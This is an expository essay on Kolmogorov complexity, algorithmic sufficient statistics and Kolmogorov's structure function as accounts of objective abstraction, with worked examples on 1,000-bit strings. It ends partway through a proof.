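# Algorithmic sufficient statistics and Kolmogorov structure functions as theories of abstraction

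## Complexity, entropy and the question of objective abstraction

An abstraction of an object is a description that keeps some facts about it and drops the rest. A road map, for example, shows junctions but leaves out the trees beside them. Which facts to keep usually depends on the description's purpose, so a forester would want a different map. It is less clear whether the object alone ever determines which facts belong in a good summary, so that people with different purposes and beliefs would arrive at the same one.

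Philosophers discuss this problem as the question of which patterns are real. Daniel Dennett proposed that real patterns are those that make the data compressible, and he interpreted high-level scientific models as compressed accounts of fine-grained behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual case for real patterns. Working in Dennett's tradition, the Barcelona philosopher Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of something given other information.

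Two mathematical proposals go further and define the abstraction itself. An algorithmic sufficient statistic splits the shortest description of one object into a model and noise, using Kolmogorov's theory of single objects. A natural latent captures what several parts of the world share, and is usually defined using Shannon's theory of random sources.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x of zeros and ones is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, stresses that it is defined for an individual object, without assuming a set or a probability distribution to which the object belongs.

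Regular strings have short programs. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the example of a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones, which can be described in about 55 bits by writing its length in binary and adding an instruction to print that many ones. The first n binary digits of π look patternless, but a program of fixed size can print them when given n, so their complexity grows only like log n (all logarithms here are base two).

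Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so the fraction of n-bit strings with K(x) < n − k is below 2^−k. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A string is incompressible when its complexity is about equal to its length, and its shortest program is then in effect "print" followed by the string. Tosses of a fair coin produce an incompressible string with overwhelming probability.

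This makes K a poor measure of structure on its own. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), an online notebook, objects that K is not a very useful measure of complexity because totally random things score highest. The objection seems right, since K counts every bit needed to reproduce x, whether the bit records a law or an accident, and a theory of abstraction has to tell the two apart.

Some authors require each program to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another, and others do not. This choice affects nearly every formula that follows, because marking the end of an n-bit string takes on the order of log n extra bits. Most theorems in this field hold only up to errors of that order, and ignoring those errors is called working at logarithmic precision. For a string of a million bits, log n is about 20.

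### The invariance theorem and its constant

The invariance theorem limits how much K(x) depends on the programming language. For any two universal languages (languages in which one can write every possible program), there is a constant c such that the two versions of K(x) differ by at most c for every string x. To prove this for Java and LISP, for example, one puts a Java-to-LISP compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x. The result is a LISP program for x that is longer only by the length of the compiler, which does not depend on x. Exchanging the two languages gives the bound in the other direction. For this reason, Grünwald and Vitányi call K(x) an objective attribute of the object, independent of how anyone describes it.

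The strength of that claim depends on the size of c. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, in a passage reproduced in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). But the theorem also allows unreasonable languages. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that every string x has complexity 0 in some optimal language, since a designer can build x into the language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) does the reverse, describing a universal machine that prints a run of n zeros less often than any other n-bit string, which makes the run the most complex of them. By the invariance theorem, this can work only while n is small enough for c to cover the resulting difference in complexity.

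In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to eliminate the constant by assigning weights to the computers themselves, on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He let universal computers emulate one another at random and looked for a stationary distribution, which would have given each computer a natural weight, but none exists on the set of all computers. He suggests that every other attempt must also fail in principle, although restricting the class of computers removes some of the dependence on the choice of computer in some situations. In their handbook chapter *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) accept that the theory is about how K grows as strings get longer, and that a bare statement that one particular string has complexity b is "not very meaningful".

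The constant matters more for abstraction than for compression. A constant of a few hundred bits is negligible compared with a million-bit string, but the model of that string may itself be only a few hundred bits long.

### Why nobody can compute K

Suppose some program computed K. Then a short program could take a number m, search all strings in order for the first with complexity at least m, and print that string. This program together with m is about 2 log m bits long, plus a constant. So the string would have complexity at least m but at most about 2 log m plus a constant, which is impossible for large m.

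One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general method for recognising when it has.

Lower bounds are much harder to prove. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives Chaitin's proof that a formal theory with only true theorems can establish "the complexity of x exceeds n" only for n below some fixed limit. He roughly estimates the limit at no more than 100,000 for most natural choices. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory contains a proof that it does.

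Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. Grünwald and Vitányi hold that the output length of an ordinary compressor such as gzip can come close to K for most strings in a set of interest. The notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* flatly denies that gzip approximates K. The two positions are compatible if the first is about most strings in a chosen set and the second is about every string. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a compressor that looks for repetitions will find almost none in them.

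### Conditional complexity and the chain rule

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. It is near zero if a simple computation leads from y to x, and near K(x) if y is no help. The chain rule connects it with the complexity of a pair:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to logarithmic error.

The complexity of the pair (x,y) is at most K(x) + K(y|x), up to the error term, because a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y yields the pair. The error term covers the bits that mark where the first program ends. The reverse inequality needs a counting argument. Let the pair have complexity m, and suppose that about 2^k strings y′ exist for which the pair (x,y′) has complexity at most m. A program given x and m can list these strings one by one, so about k bits are enough to pick out y, and K(y|x) is at most about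 k. There are only about 2^m pairs of complexity at most m, so at most about 2^(m−k) strings can appear in as many of them as x does. About m − k bits are enough to pick out x among those strings, so K(x) + K(y|x) is at most about m.

Better proofs will not remove the logarithmic error. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the rule holds to within a constant if we condition on the shortest program for x instead of x itself. That program also gives the value of K(x), which no algorithm can compute from x alone.

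The algorithmic mutual information of two strings, I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), is the number of bits saved by describing them together. By the chain rule it equals K(y) − K(y|x) at logarithmic precision, and it is symmetric, so x shortens the description of y by as much as y shortens the description of x. Kolmogorov illustrated this with a map, which gives a good deal of information about a region of the earth's surface, even though the microstructure of the paper and ink has no relation to the microstructure of the ground.

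### Entropy and its link to complexity

Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 starts from a random source with known probabilities. Bédard introduces it with a race of eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Numbering the horses would take three bits per race. A better code gives the favourite a codeword of one bit, the next three horses two, three and four bits, and the outsiders six bits each. The average is then two bits. That is the entropy of the race,

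H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

and no code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity has a lower average length.

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Entropy satisfies the chain rule H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) exactly. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is zero when X and Y are independent and positive otherwise. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if, once Y is known, learning X does not change the probability of any value of Z: p(z|y,x) = p(z|y), or equivalently I(X;Z|Y) = 0. For example, two tosses of a coin are conditionally independent given its bias. When the bias is unknown, a head on the first toss makes a head on the second more probable, because it is evidence that the coin is biased towards heads. For someone who already knows the bias, the first toss is no evidence about the second.

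All these quantities are properties of a distribution, whereas K is a property of a single string. A source that emits only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if both messages are very complex strings. Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but did not see how it could measure the information in a novel. A novel is a single object, and to calculate its entropy, someone would have to invent a set of possible novels and assign each a probability.

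The two theories nevertheless agree on average. Let P be a computable distribution, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that

0 ≤ Σ P(x)K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on P. The lower bound holds because the shortest programs themselves form a code, and no code beats the entropy on average. For the upper bound, write a program that contains P, constructs the best code for P and decodes the codeword of x, which has about log 1/P(x) bits. Only the description of P comes on top. With n tosses of a coin whose bias is a simple fraction, the entropy grows in proportion to n and K(P) only like log n, so the difference per toss vanishes.

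The term K(P) is essential. If a distribution puts all its probability on one incompressible string of n bits, its entropy is zero but its expected complexity is about n. K(P) accounts for this gap. A program that computes the distribution can be used to find the string, so K(P) is also about n. Similarly, the expected algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) equals the Shannon mutual information I(X;Y) up to a small multiple of K(P). Entropies and complexities also satisfy the same linear inequalities, up to logarithmic precision for complexities.

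### Fisher's sufficient statistic

Statisticians had an exact notion of a lossless summary before either theory existed. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher held that a good statistic (a quantity calculated from the data) must "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample".

For example, suppose we toss a coin n times, with an unknown probability θ of heads. A particular sequence with s heads has probability θ^s(1−θ)^(n−s), whatever the order of heads and tails. Once s is known, each sequence with s heads therefore has a probability of one divided by the number of such sequences, which doesn't depend on θ. Seven heads in ten tosses can occur in 120 orders, and given seven heads, each order has probability 1/120 whether the coin is fair or heavily loaded. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic because, once it is known, the order carries no further information about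 the bias.

The number of heads followed by another head is not a sufficient statistic for the coin's bias. The number of heads in odd positions together with the number in even positions is sufficient, but it keeps more information than necessary. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic, and the total number of heads is minimal in this sense. In Shannon's terms, a statistic S is sufficient when it preserves the mutual information between the bias Θ and the data X, so that I(Θ;X) = I(Θ;S(X)) for every prior distribution over the bias. Processing the data can never increase this mutual information.

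However, sufficiency is always relative to a family of distributions, which here is the family of independent tosses with one fixed bias. If each toss could depend on the one before, the order would matter. Ten tosses that alternate strictly between heads and tails have the same count as ten with five heads in a jumbled order, so the count alone would not reveal the alternation. Fisher's theory does not specify the family. Grünwald and Vitányi present the algorithmic sufficient statistic as a way to fill this gap, since it admits all computable models at once.

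### Four tests of objectivity

The mathematics does not determine what "objective" should mean for an abstraction, so the four tests used here to compare algorithmic sufficient statistics with natural latents are a choice. Someone who cares only about agreement between observers could reasonably drop the tests that measure anything else.

An abstraction passes the data test if the data determine it, regardless of the observer's prior or choice of model class. Fisher's sufficient statistics don't depend on the prior, but they do depend on the model class. In a series of coin flips, for example, the number of heads is sufficient whatever the observer believed beforehand about the coin's bias, but only within the model class the statistician chose.

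Under the agreement test, two observers who both meet the definition on the same data must each be able to compute the other's result from their own. For results A and B, this means that both K(A|B) and K(B|A) are near zero. The results need not be identical, since one person may count heads and another tails. Fisher's minimal sufficient statistics do well on this test because each is a function of every other.

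The language test requires that changing the description language make little difference. K(x) passes for long strings, by the invariance theorem. An abstraction built on K may still fail, because the theorem limits only the change in total description length, and the abstraction divides that length into parts. The totals in two languages could differ by only a few hundred bits and still be divided differently.

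The feasibility test is whether an observer with finite means can find the abstraction. The number of heads in a sequence of coin flips passes, since anyone can count them. A definition that relies on exact values of K has trouble meeting the test because no algorithm computes K, so much depends on whether a substitute that is easier to compute would suffice.

A complete copy of the data passes all four tests: it is determined by the data, is the same for every observer, doesn't change with the choice of language, and takes no work to find. But a copy is not an abstraction, so the tests are hard to pass only for a definition that requires the observer to leave something out.

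## Splitting one object into a model and noise

A jumbled record of 100 coin tosses and a record of 100 heads each have probability 2^−100 if the coin is fair. Yet a fair coin is a believable explanation of the jumbled record but a poor explanation of the 100 heads, which a two-headed coin would explain much better. In *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2015) ask why, if "always heads" is a good explanation of the 100 heads, "always this jumbled record" should be a bad explanation of the jumbled record. Both explanations give their data probability one.

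They argue that both puzzles can be resolved with complexity but not with classical statistics. Nearly all records of 100 tosses are incompressible, so the jumbled record is a typical member of the set of all such records. The run of heads has a very short program, so it is not typical. Complexity also resolves the second puzzle, because a model that contains only the jumbled record is as complex as the record itself, whereas "always heads" is simple. On this account, a good model of x is a simple model of which x is a typical member.

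The theory starts from a single string x, produced by a device that we know nothing about and cannot run again. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, concede that this is rarely the situation in practice, and that people often care more about predicting next month's oil prices than about fitting a model to past ones.

### Describing a string in two parts

In this theory, a model of a string x is a finite set A of strings that contains x. For example, if x has 1,000 bits and 250 of them are ones, one model of x is the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 250 ones. The complexity of a model A, written K(A), is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of A and then halts.

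Anyone can use A to describe x in two steps. The description first gives the shortest program for A, and then the position of x in the list of A's members in alphabetical order. Numbering |A| members takes log|A| bits. A fixed program can read both parts and print x, so

K(x) ≤ K(A) + log|A|.

This holds up to a constant if programs mark their own end, and otherwise up to a logarithmic error. The right-hand side is the length of the two-part description. The first part is the model, and the second is what remains of x once the model is known, which is noise relative to that model. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi takes x to be a series of astronomical observations. The first part then holds the laws of gravity and the parameter settings, and the second holds the measurement errors.

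Consider a string x of 1,000 bits that has 250 ones and no other pattern. It takes about 20 bits to write down the numbers 1,000 and 250, plus a constant for the program that lists all strings of a given length with a given number of ones. There are about 2^806 such strings, so the position of x takes about 806 bits. The two-part description is therefore about 826 bits long, plus the constant, whereas copying x out takes 1,000. (The other figures for this example leave out constants as well.)

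No other description of x is much shorter. "No other pattern" means that K(x|A) is about 806 bits, so even with A as input, a program that outputs x can't be much shorter than x's position in A. A short program can compute A from x by counting the ones, so x has about the same complexity as the pair (x,A). By the chain rule, that complexity is K(A) + K(x|A), or about 826 bits.

A string has many two-part descriptions, one for each set that contains it, and it is not obvious which of them separates the regularities from the noise. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi compare the problem to looking at a painting, where the relevant information could be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest. To force a sensible division, they use a mathematical condition on the length of the description.

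### Two ways to waste bits

The randomness deficiency of x in A is

log|A| − K(x|A).

The deficiency is never noticeably negative, because x can always be described by its position in A. It is close to zero for most members, since fewer than one in 2^k has a deficiency above k. This bound follows from the same count of short programs that shows most strings are incompressible.

A large deficiency means that x has some special feature. Suppose a simple property picks out a small subset of A that contains x. Then naming the property and giving x's position in the subset takes fewer bits than giving x's position in A. By contrast, a member with a small deficiency has every simple property that the great majority of A's members have.

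Statisticians use tests to look for special features, and randomness deficiency is in a sense the best possible test. A test here gives each member of A a score, such that the average of 2^score over A is at most one, so high scores are rare. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if an algorithm can approximate a test's scores from below, those scores exceed the randomness deficiency by at most a constant that depends on the test. So if the deficiency of x is small, every such test gives x a low score.

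The optimality deficiency of A as a model of x is

K(A) + log|A| − K(x),

the number of bits that the two-part description wastes against the shortest program for x. Subtracting the randomness deficiency from it leaves K(A) + K(x|A) − K(x). By the chain rule, K(A) + K(x|A) is the complexity of the pair (x,A), which also equals K(x) + K(A|x). At logarithmic precision, therefore,

optimality deficiency = randomness deficiency + K(A|x).

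Since K(A|x) cannot be negative, the randomness deficiency never exceeds the optimality deficiency. The equation also shows that a two-part description is too long if x is special within A, so that specifying its position takes more bits than necessary, or if A contains information that x does not.

Vereshchagin and Shen show that K(A|x) alone can account for n wasted bits. Their example starts with an incompressible string x of n bits and uses the set of all n-bit strings as the model. Describing the set takes about log n bits and giving the position of x takes n bits, so there is no waste at logarithmic precision. They then remove from the set a single incompressible string y that is unrelated to x, so that K(x,y) is about 2n. The remaining set still contains x and has almost 2^n members. Knowing y does not help to find x, so x is as typical a member as before. But y can be computed from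 the full list of remaining strings, so the complexity of the model has risen to about n. The two-part description now takes n + n bits for a string of complexity n, and the n wasted bits all describe y.

Gács and colleagues give a less artificial example. Take a random string y, and let the model be the set of all strings of the same length that have a zero wherever y has a one. If y has 1,000 bits, about 500 of them are ones, so members of the set can differ only in the other 500 places. A randomly chosen member x has about 250 ones. Specifying x given the set takes about 500 bits, so x is typical of the set. But x also resembles the earlier string with 250 ones and no other pattern, so its complexity is about 826 bits, while describing it through y takes about 1,510. A model that accurately describes how x was generated can therefore be wasteful, because x carries only part of the information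 in y.

The table compares four models of such a string, in bits.

| Model | Model part | Position part | Total | Randomness deficiency | K(A given x) | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 184 | 0 | 184 |
| Strings of 1,000 bits with 250 ones | 20 | 806 | 826 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strings with a zero wherever y has one | 1,010 | 500 | 1,510 | 0 | 684 | 684 |
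| Only x | 826 | 0 | 826 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

An algorithmic sufficient statistic for x is a model whose optimality deficiency is near zero. By the equation above, a model A is sufficient exactly when x is a typical member of it and K(A|x) is near zero. Gács and colleagues prove this equivalence to within a constant, provided that the complexity of A is conditioned on the shortest program for x instead of on x itself. Kolmogorov reportedly described the approach at a conference in Tallinn in 1973, and Thomas Cover later named such models "sufficient statistics".

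The number of sufficient statistics a string has depends on how much waste one tolerates. Vitányi shows that if the tolerance is a fixed constant, the number is at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This is because a two-part description without waste is itself a shortest program for x, and no string has many shortest programs. The result is promising for the data test, since x alone reduces the candidates to a short list. Finding those candidates remains a problem, because no algorithm computes K.

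The last row of the table is the set {x}, whose only member is x. It is a sufficient statistic for every string. Its complexity is K(x) up to a constant, specifying x's position in the set takes no bits, and x is trivially typical of it. This is the right model for the record of 100 heads. For the string with 250 ones, it is useless as a summary because the model part includes all 806 bits of noise. It is the algorithmic counterpart of the complete copy of the data, which passed all four tests without being an abstraction.

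At a logarithmic tolerance, there are also many sufficient statistics between the two extremes. For example, we can cut the list of strings with 250 ones into 2^100 blocks of equal size and use the block containing x as the model. Describing the block takes about 100 more bits than describing the whole list, but giving x's position within the block takes 100 fewer bits than giving its position in the list, so the total hardly changes. The extra 100 bits in the model are still noise, since they only record where x happens to be in the list.

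A minimal sufficient statistic avoids this because it has the least complexity of all sufficient statistics. The two parts of a sufficient description add up to about K(x), so the simplest sufficient model is also the largest set. For the string with 250 ones, it is the set of all strings of the same length with 250 ones. A string can have more than one minimal sufficient statistic.

Logarithmic precision is too coarse to settle the case for a string this short. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so a theorem that holds only to within a few multiples of log n cannot be used to distinguish a 20-bit model from a 10-bit one. The model "all strings of 1,000 bits" wastes 184 bits compared with "250 ones", and this difference grows in proportion to the length. For a million bits of which a quarter are ones, the model that states the number of ones takes only about 40 bits to describe, while the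 set of all strings of that length wastes about 189,000.

The positions of the ones matter as well as their number. One example, an instance of a construction in the survey by Vereshchagin and Shen, is a string of 500 random bits followed by 500 zeros. Its natural model is the set of all 1,000-bit strings whose second half is zero. Describing the set takes about 10 bits, and identifying the string within it takes another 500. This total is as short as possible because the first half is incompressible, so the set is a minimal sufficient statistic.

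Suppose that the random half contains exactly 250 ones, the most likely number. The string then also belongs to the set of strings with 250 ones, which was the right model in the earlier example. Specifying its position in that set takes 806 bits, but about 500 bits are enough to describe the string, so this description wastes more than 300 bits. The same model can therefore be sufficient for one string with 250 ones and far from sufficient for another.

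### Sets, distributions and functions

Using finite sets as models instead of probability distributions, the more common choice in statistics, makes little difference at logarithmic precision. A set A corresponds to the distribution that gives each of its members probability 1/|A|. Conversely, a distribution P with a finite description can be replaced by the set of all strings whose probability is at least about P(x). This set has at most about 1/P(x) members, since their probabilities add up to at most one. The position of x in the set so takes at most about log 1/P(x) bits, which is the length of the codeword for x in the best code for P. Describing the set takes only the description of P and the threshold, and the threshold adds about log n bits.

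The difference is small for the string x with 250 ones. If P describes 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands on one with probability 1/4, the codeword for x has about 811 bits. The strings at least as probable as x are those with at most 250 ones, and giving the position of x among them takes about 807 bits, compared with 806 among the strings with exactly 250 ones.

This equivalence holds for one string at a time. Vereshchagin and Shen note that a set cannot always replace a distribution when a single model has to explain several strings from independent repetitions of the same experiment.

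A total function, computed by a program that halts on every input, is a still more general kind of model. The description of x consists of a program for the function f and the shortest input d for which f(d) = x. Vitányi illustrates this with a string that repeats two bits 13 times. The function prints those bits as many times as its input specifies, and the input is 13. The pattern is the regular part, and the number of repetitions counts as accidental, as it would if the observer had stopped recording at a random moment.

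Total functions include the other two kinds of model, because a program that decodes the codewords of a distribution is a function from codewords to strings. A total function f can also be converted into a set by running it on every input up to the length of d and collecting the outputs. Every run halts, so the list is eventually complete, and the position of x in it takes about as many bits as d. Only the length of d has to be added to the description, which takes about log n bits. Vitányi concludes that the amount of meaningful information in x differs by at most a logarithmic term between the three kinds of model. The complexity of the simplest sufficient function is called the sophistication of x.

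The equivalence fails if functions are allowed to run forever on some inputs. One such function is the universal machine, which runs any program it is given. Its description has a fixed length, and it prints x when given the shortest program for x. It is therefore a sufficient statistic of almost zero complexity for every string, and everything specific to x ends up in the part that is supposed to be noise.

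Vitányi acknowledges that this could make the split seem less objective than one had hoped. He replies that, as the class of models widens, the amount of meaningful information stays nearly the same from sets to total functions and falls to zero only when the class includes a universal machine. The reply has some force, since three quite different kinds of model give the same answer. Still, the restriction to total functions is there to keep the split from being trivial, and nothing in x itself requires it.

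### Why the program must print the whole set

A similar problem arises with finite sets, which is why the program for A must print every member and then halt. Suppose a program only had to print the members one by one, without ever indicating that the list is complete. Let S_k be the set of all strings with complexity at most k. A program that contains the number k can run all programs of up to k bits in parallel and print each output as it appears. It eventually prints every member of S_k, but in general no one can tell when the list is complete.

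The program for S_k is about log k bits long, and S_k has fewer than 2^(k+1) members. The two-part description of any string x of complexity k using S_k therefore takes k bits, up to a logarithmic error. S_k would then be a sufficient statistic for every string of complexity k. The string with 250 ones would have the same model as a string of equal complexity consisting of random bits followed by zeros, and the model would contain no information about either string except its complexity, k.

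Gács and colleagues call a description of a set explicit if it lets one compute the exact number of members, and implicit if it gives only the approximate logarithm of that number. They prove that, under implicit description, S_k is a minimal sufficient statistic for every string of complexity k. They conclude that the unrestricted notion, though intuitively appealing, seems to miss most of what is relevant. For example, the first n digits of π, whose complexity is about log n, would share their model with most random strings of about log n bits.

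S_k is no longer a simple model if the complete list is required. Given all of S_k, a short program can find the first string that is not on the list. That string has complexity above k by definition, so the list itself must have complexity of at least about k. The two-part description now takes about 2k bits, which is about k more than necessary.

The same caution applies to distributions, so Vereshchagin and Shen require a program that computes the probability of any string to any desired accuracy. A randomised program that generates strings with the right frequencies is not enough, because it may run forever on some of its coin tosses, and then nobody can compute each output's probability.

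### One model and one datum

Algorithmic sufficiency relates one set to one string, whereas Fisher's sufficiency concerns a whole family of distributions and holds on average over the data. The algorithmic version requires no parameter, prior, or averaging over other possible data. Gács and colleagues therefore call it an absolute relation between the individual model and the individual data sample.

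The difference appears in strings with hidden regularities, such as 1,000 bits that alternate strictly between one and zero. For independent tosses with a fixed bias, the number of ones is sufficient in Fisher's sense even if the tosses produce this string. But specifying the string's position among all strings with 500 ones takes about 995 bits, and almost all of them are unnecessary, because a very short program can print the string if it is given the length. The string therefore has no algorithmic sufficient statistic if the only permitted models are sets defined by a number of ones, though the set containing only the string is one if every finite set is permitted.

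To compare the two notions formally, Gács and colleagues reintroduce the parameter θ and assume that it has a computable joint distribution with the data x. They measure how much of the algorithmic mutual information between θ and x is lost when a statistic S(x) replaces x. If S is computable and sufficient in Fisher's sense, the loss is at most of order k with probability at least 1 − 1/k. Conversely, if S loses no more than a constant number of bits except with a probability of about 1/n, then it also preserves Shannon's mutual information up to a constant. These constants depend on the complexity of the joint distribution, as they did in the comparison of K with entropy. So the two notions agree for most data from a simple source but can differ for a single string.

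Although the theory permits every finite set as a model, Gács and colleagues write that algorithmic statistics "if applied unrestrained cannot give much insight into the meaning of the data", and that in practice a statistician has to use background information to choose a suitable class of models before looking for the best one in it. But then the result depends again on the observer's choice of model class, which the theory was supposed to prevent. Also, some strings, like the alternating one, have no sufficient statistic in a restricted class.

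## The structure function: the best model at each level of complexity

Statisticians often have to settle for simple models, and a class of simple models may contain no sufficient statistic for the data x. Kolmogorov proposed studying this situation by limiting only the complexity of the models. For each limit, his structure function gives the size of the smallest model of x within that limit. It covers every limit, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

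Kolmogorov presented the idea in Tallinn, in 1973 or 1974 depending on the account, and to the Moscow Mathematical Society on 16 April 1974. He wrote only a few lines about it, so for *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004), Vereshchagin and Vitányi asked people who had known of it at the time. Thomas Cover remembered spending "many long hours" trying to understand the motivation. Péter Gács recalled that Kolmogorov drew a curve approaching a diagonal line. Leonid Levin said that Kolmogorov had asked him which curves were possible. Levin found an answer but never published it, because he did not believe that strings with the strangest curves could exist in the world.

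### The curve and the sufficiency line

For a string x and a complexity limit a, the structure function is

h_x(a) = the least log|A| among models A of x with K(A) ≤ a.

h_x(a) is the number of bits needed to give the position of x in the smallest model containing x that the limit a allows. Raising the limit only adds models, so h_x(a) never increases. Once a reaches about log n, the set of all n-bit strings is available, so h_x(a) is at most n. When a reaches about K(x), the set {x} is also available and h_x(a) is zero.

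A two-part description of x can't be noticeably shorter than K(x), so a + h_x(a) is always at least about K(x). The graph of h_x(a) against a therefore stays on or above the diagonal line a + h = K(x), called the sufficiency line. Where the graph touches this line, the smallest model is a sufficient statistic. The smallest a at which they touch gives the minimal sufficient statistic.

### The slope rule

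The curve also has to fall at a minimum rate. We can cut any model into equal pieces, just like the list of strings with 250 ones. If a model A of x has 2^j members and we cut it into 2^s pieces, the piece that contains x has 2^(j−s) members. To describe it, we need the program for A and the number of the piece, which takes s bits, plus about log s bits to mark where the number ends. The cut has therefore moved s bits from the position into the model, and the total length is nearly unchanged. It follows that

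h_x(a + s) ≤ h_x(a) − s, up to logarithmic error.

So the curve falls by at least one bit for each extra bit of complexity, and the sum a + h_x(a) never noticeably rises. Once the curve reaches the sufficiency line, it stays there, because the sum can't noticeably rise and K(x) is its lower bound.

The reverse step, from a small complex model to a larger and simpler one, is not always possible. Vereshchagin and Shen conclude that if two models give descriptions of the same total length, we should prefer the larger set. We can cut the larger set into parts to get a model as small as the other one and about as complex, but we may not be able to get a simpler model from the smaller set.

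### Four strings of 1,000 bits

The table gives the structure functions of four 1,000-bit strings, ignoring logarithmic terms. The last two columns show how the minimal sufficient statistic divides the information in each string.

| String | K(x) | h(100) | h(200) | h(300) | h(400) | h(500) | Model bits | Noise bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
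| Half zeros | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Stepped | 500 | 900 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Antistochastic | 400 | 900 | 800 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The random string's curve starts at 1,000 bits and falls by one bit for each bit of model complexity, so it lies on the sufficiency line, a + h = 1,000, from the start. The minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, and all the information in the string is noise.

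The half-zero string from earlier has 500 random bits followed by 500 zeros. Its minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all strings of the same length whose second half is zero. This set has very low complexity, so the curve starts at 500 and follows the line a + h = 500 down to zero.

The stepped string has the same complexity as the half-zero string but a different curve. Up to a = 200, the curve follows h = 1,000 − a, so no model in this range is smaller than the parts made by dividing the set of all strings into 2^a equal parts. At a = 200, the curve drops from 800 to 300 and meets the sufficiency line, which it then follows to zero at a = 500. The minimal sufficient statistic therefore has a complexity of 200 bits. Simpler models underfit the string, and more complex ones overfit it. For example, a sufficient model of 300 bits contains 100 bits of noise.

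The antistochastic string's curve matches the random string's until a = 400, where it drops from 600 to zero. The only sufficient statistic is essentially {x}, so none of the string's information counts as noise that a summary could leave out.

At this length, logarithmic errors can blur the corners of the curves by some tens of bits.

In his Moscow abstract, Kolmogorov called a string "random" in a negative sense if it has no simple definition. Such a string is random in a positive, probabilistic sense only if its curve reaches some value at a low complexity and then falls by about one bit for each additional bit of complexity. The random and half-zero strings are random in the positive sense, but the antistochastic string is random only in the negative sense.

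### Why the smallest model also fits best

A small model is not obviously a good explanation, since x might be an unusual member of it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi therefore also consider β_x(a), the least randomness deficiency of x in any model of complexity at most a. An earlier survey of Kolmogorov's work had preferred this function because it measures fit directly, whereas the use of h_x was a mystery. Their central theorem is that the two functions contain the same information:

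β_x(a) = a + h_x(a) − K(x),

up to logarithmic errors in a and in the value. So the height of the curve above the sufficiency line is the randomness deficiency of the best-fitting model at that level. At a = 150, the curve of the stepped string is 500 bits above the line, and every model that simple has a randomness deficiency of at least about 500 bits. At a = 200 the deficiency is zero. A very small increase in the permitted complexity can thus turn a bad fit into a perfect one.

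Half of the theorem follows because the randomness deficiency never exceeds the optimality deficiency. The smallest model of complexity at most a has an optimality deficiency of at most a + h_x(a) − K(x), so its randomness deficiency is also at most that amount. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi had already observed this and asked whether the converse holds.

The converse requires that no other model at the same level fits better. This is difficult to prove because x can be typical of a model that contains a lot of irrelevant information, such as the earlier model based on the random string y, which wasted 684 bits. The two deficiencies of a model A differ by K(A|x). If they differ by k bits, the proof has to show that there is a model k bits simpler than A and no larger.

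Vereshchagin and Shen first show that x must have many models like A. Let A have complexity i and 2^j members. Given x, i and j, a program can list all models of x with complexity at most i and at most 2^j members. A is on this list, so its position there is enough to identify it. Since K(A|x) is k, the position must take about k bits, so the list has at least about 2^k entries.

There are about 2^i sets of complexity at most i, and each set considered here has at most 2^j members, so there are at most about 2^(i+j) memberships in total. At most about 2^(i+j−k) strings can therefore have 2^k or more of these sets as models.

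The last step is to divide these strings into a small number of groups. A program finds the sets one after another and counts, for each string, how many of the sets found so far contain it. Whenever an unreleased string's count reaches 2^k, the program releases a batch of all unreleased strings whose count is at least 2^(k−1). Every remaining string has a count below 2^(k−1), so the program must find at least 2^(k−1) more sets before the next batch. There are only about 2^i sets, so there can be only about 2^(i−k) batches, up to a factor of two. Lowering the threshold from 2^k to 2^(k−1) at most doubles the bound on the number of released strings, so the program can cut large batches into pieces of at most 2^j strings and still have only about 2^(i−k) pieces.

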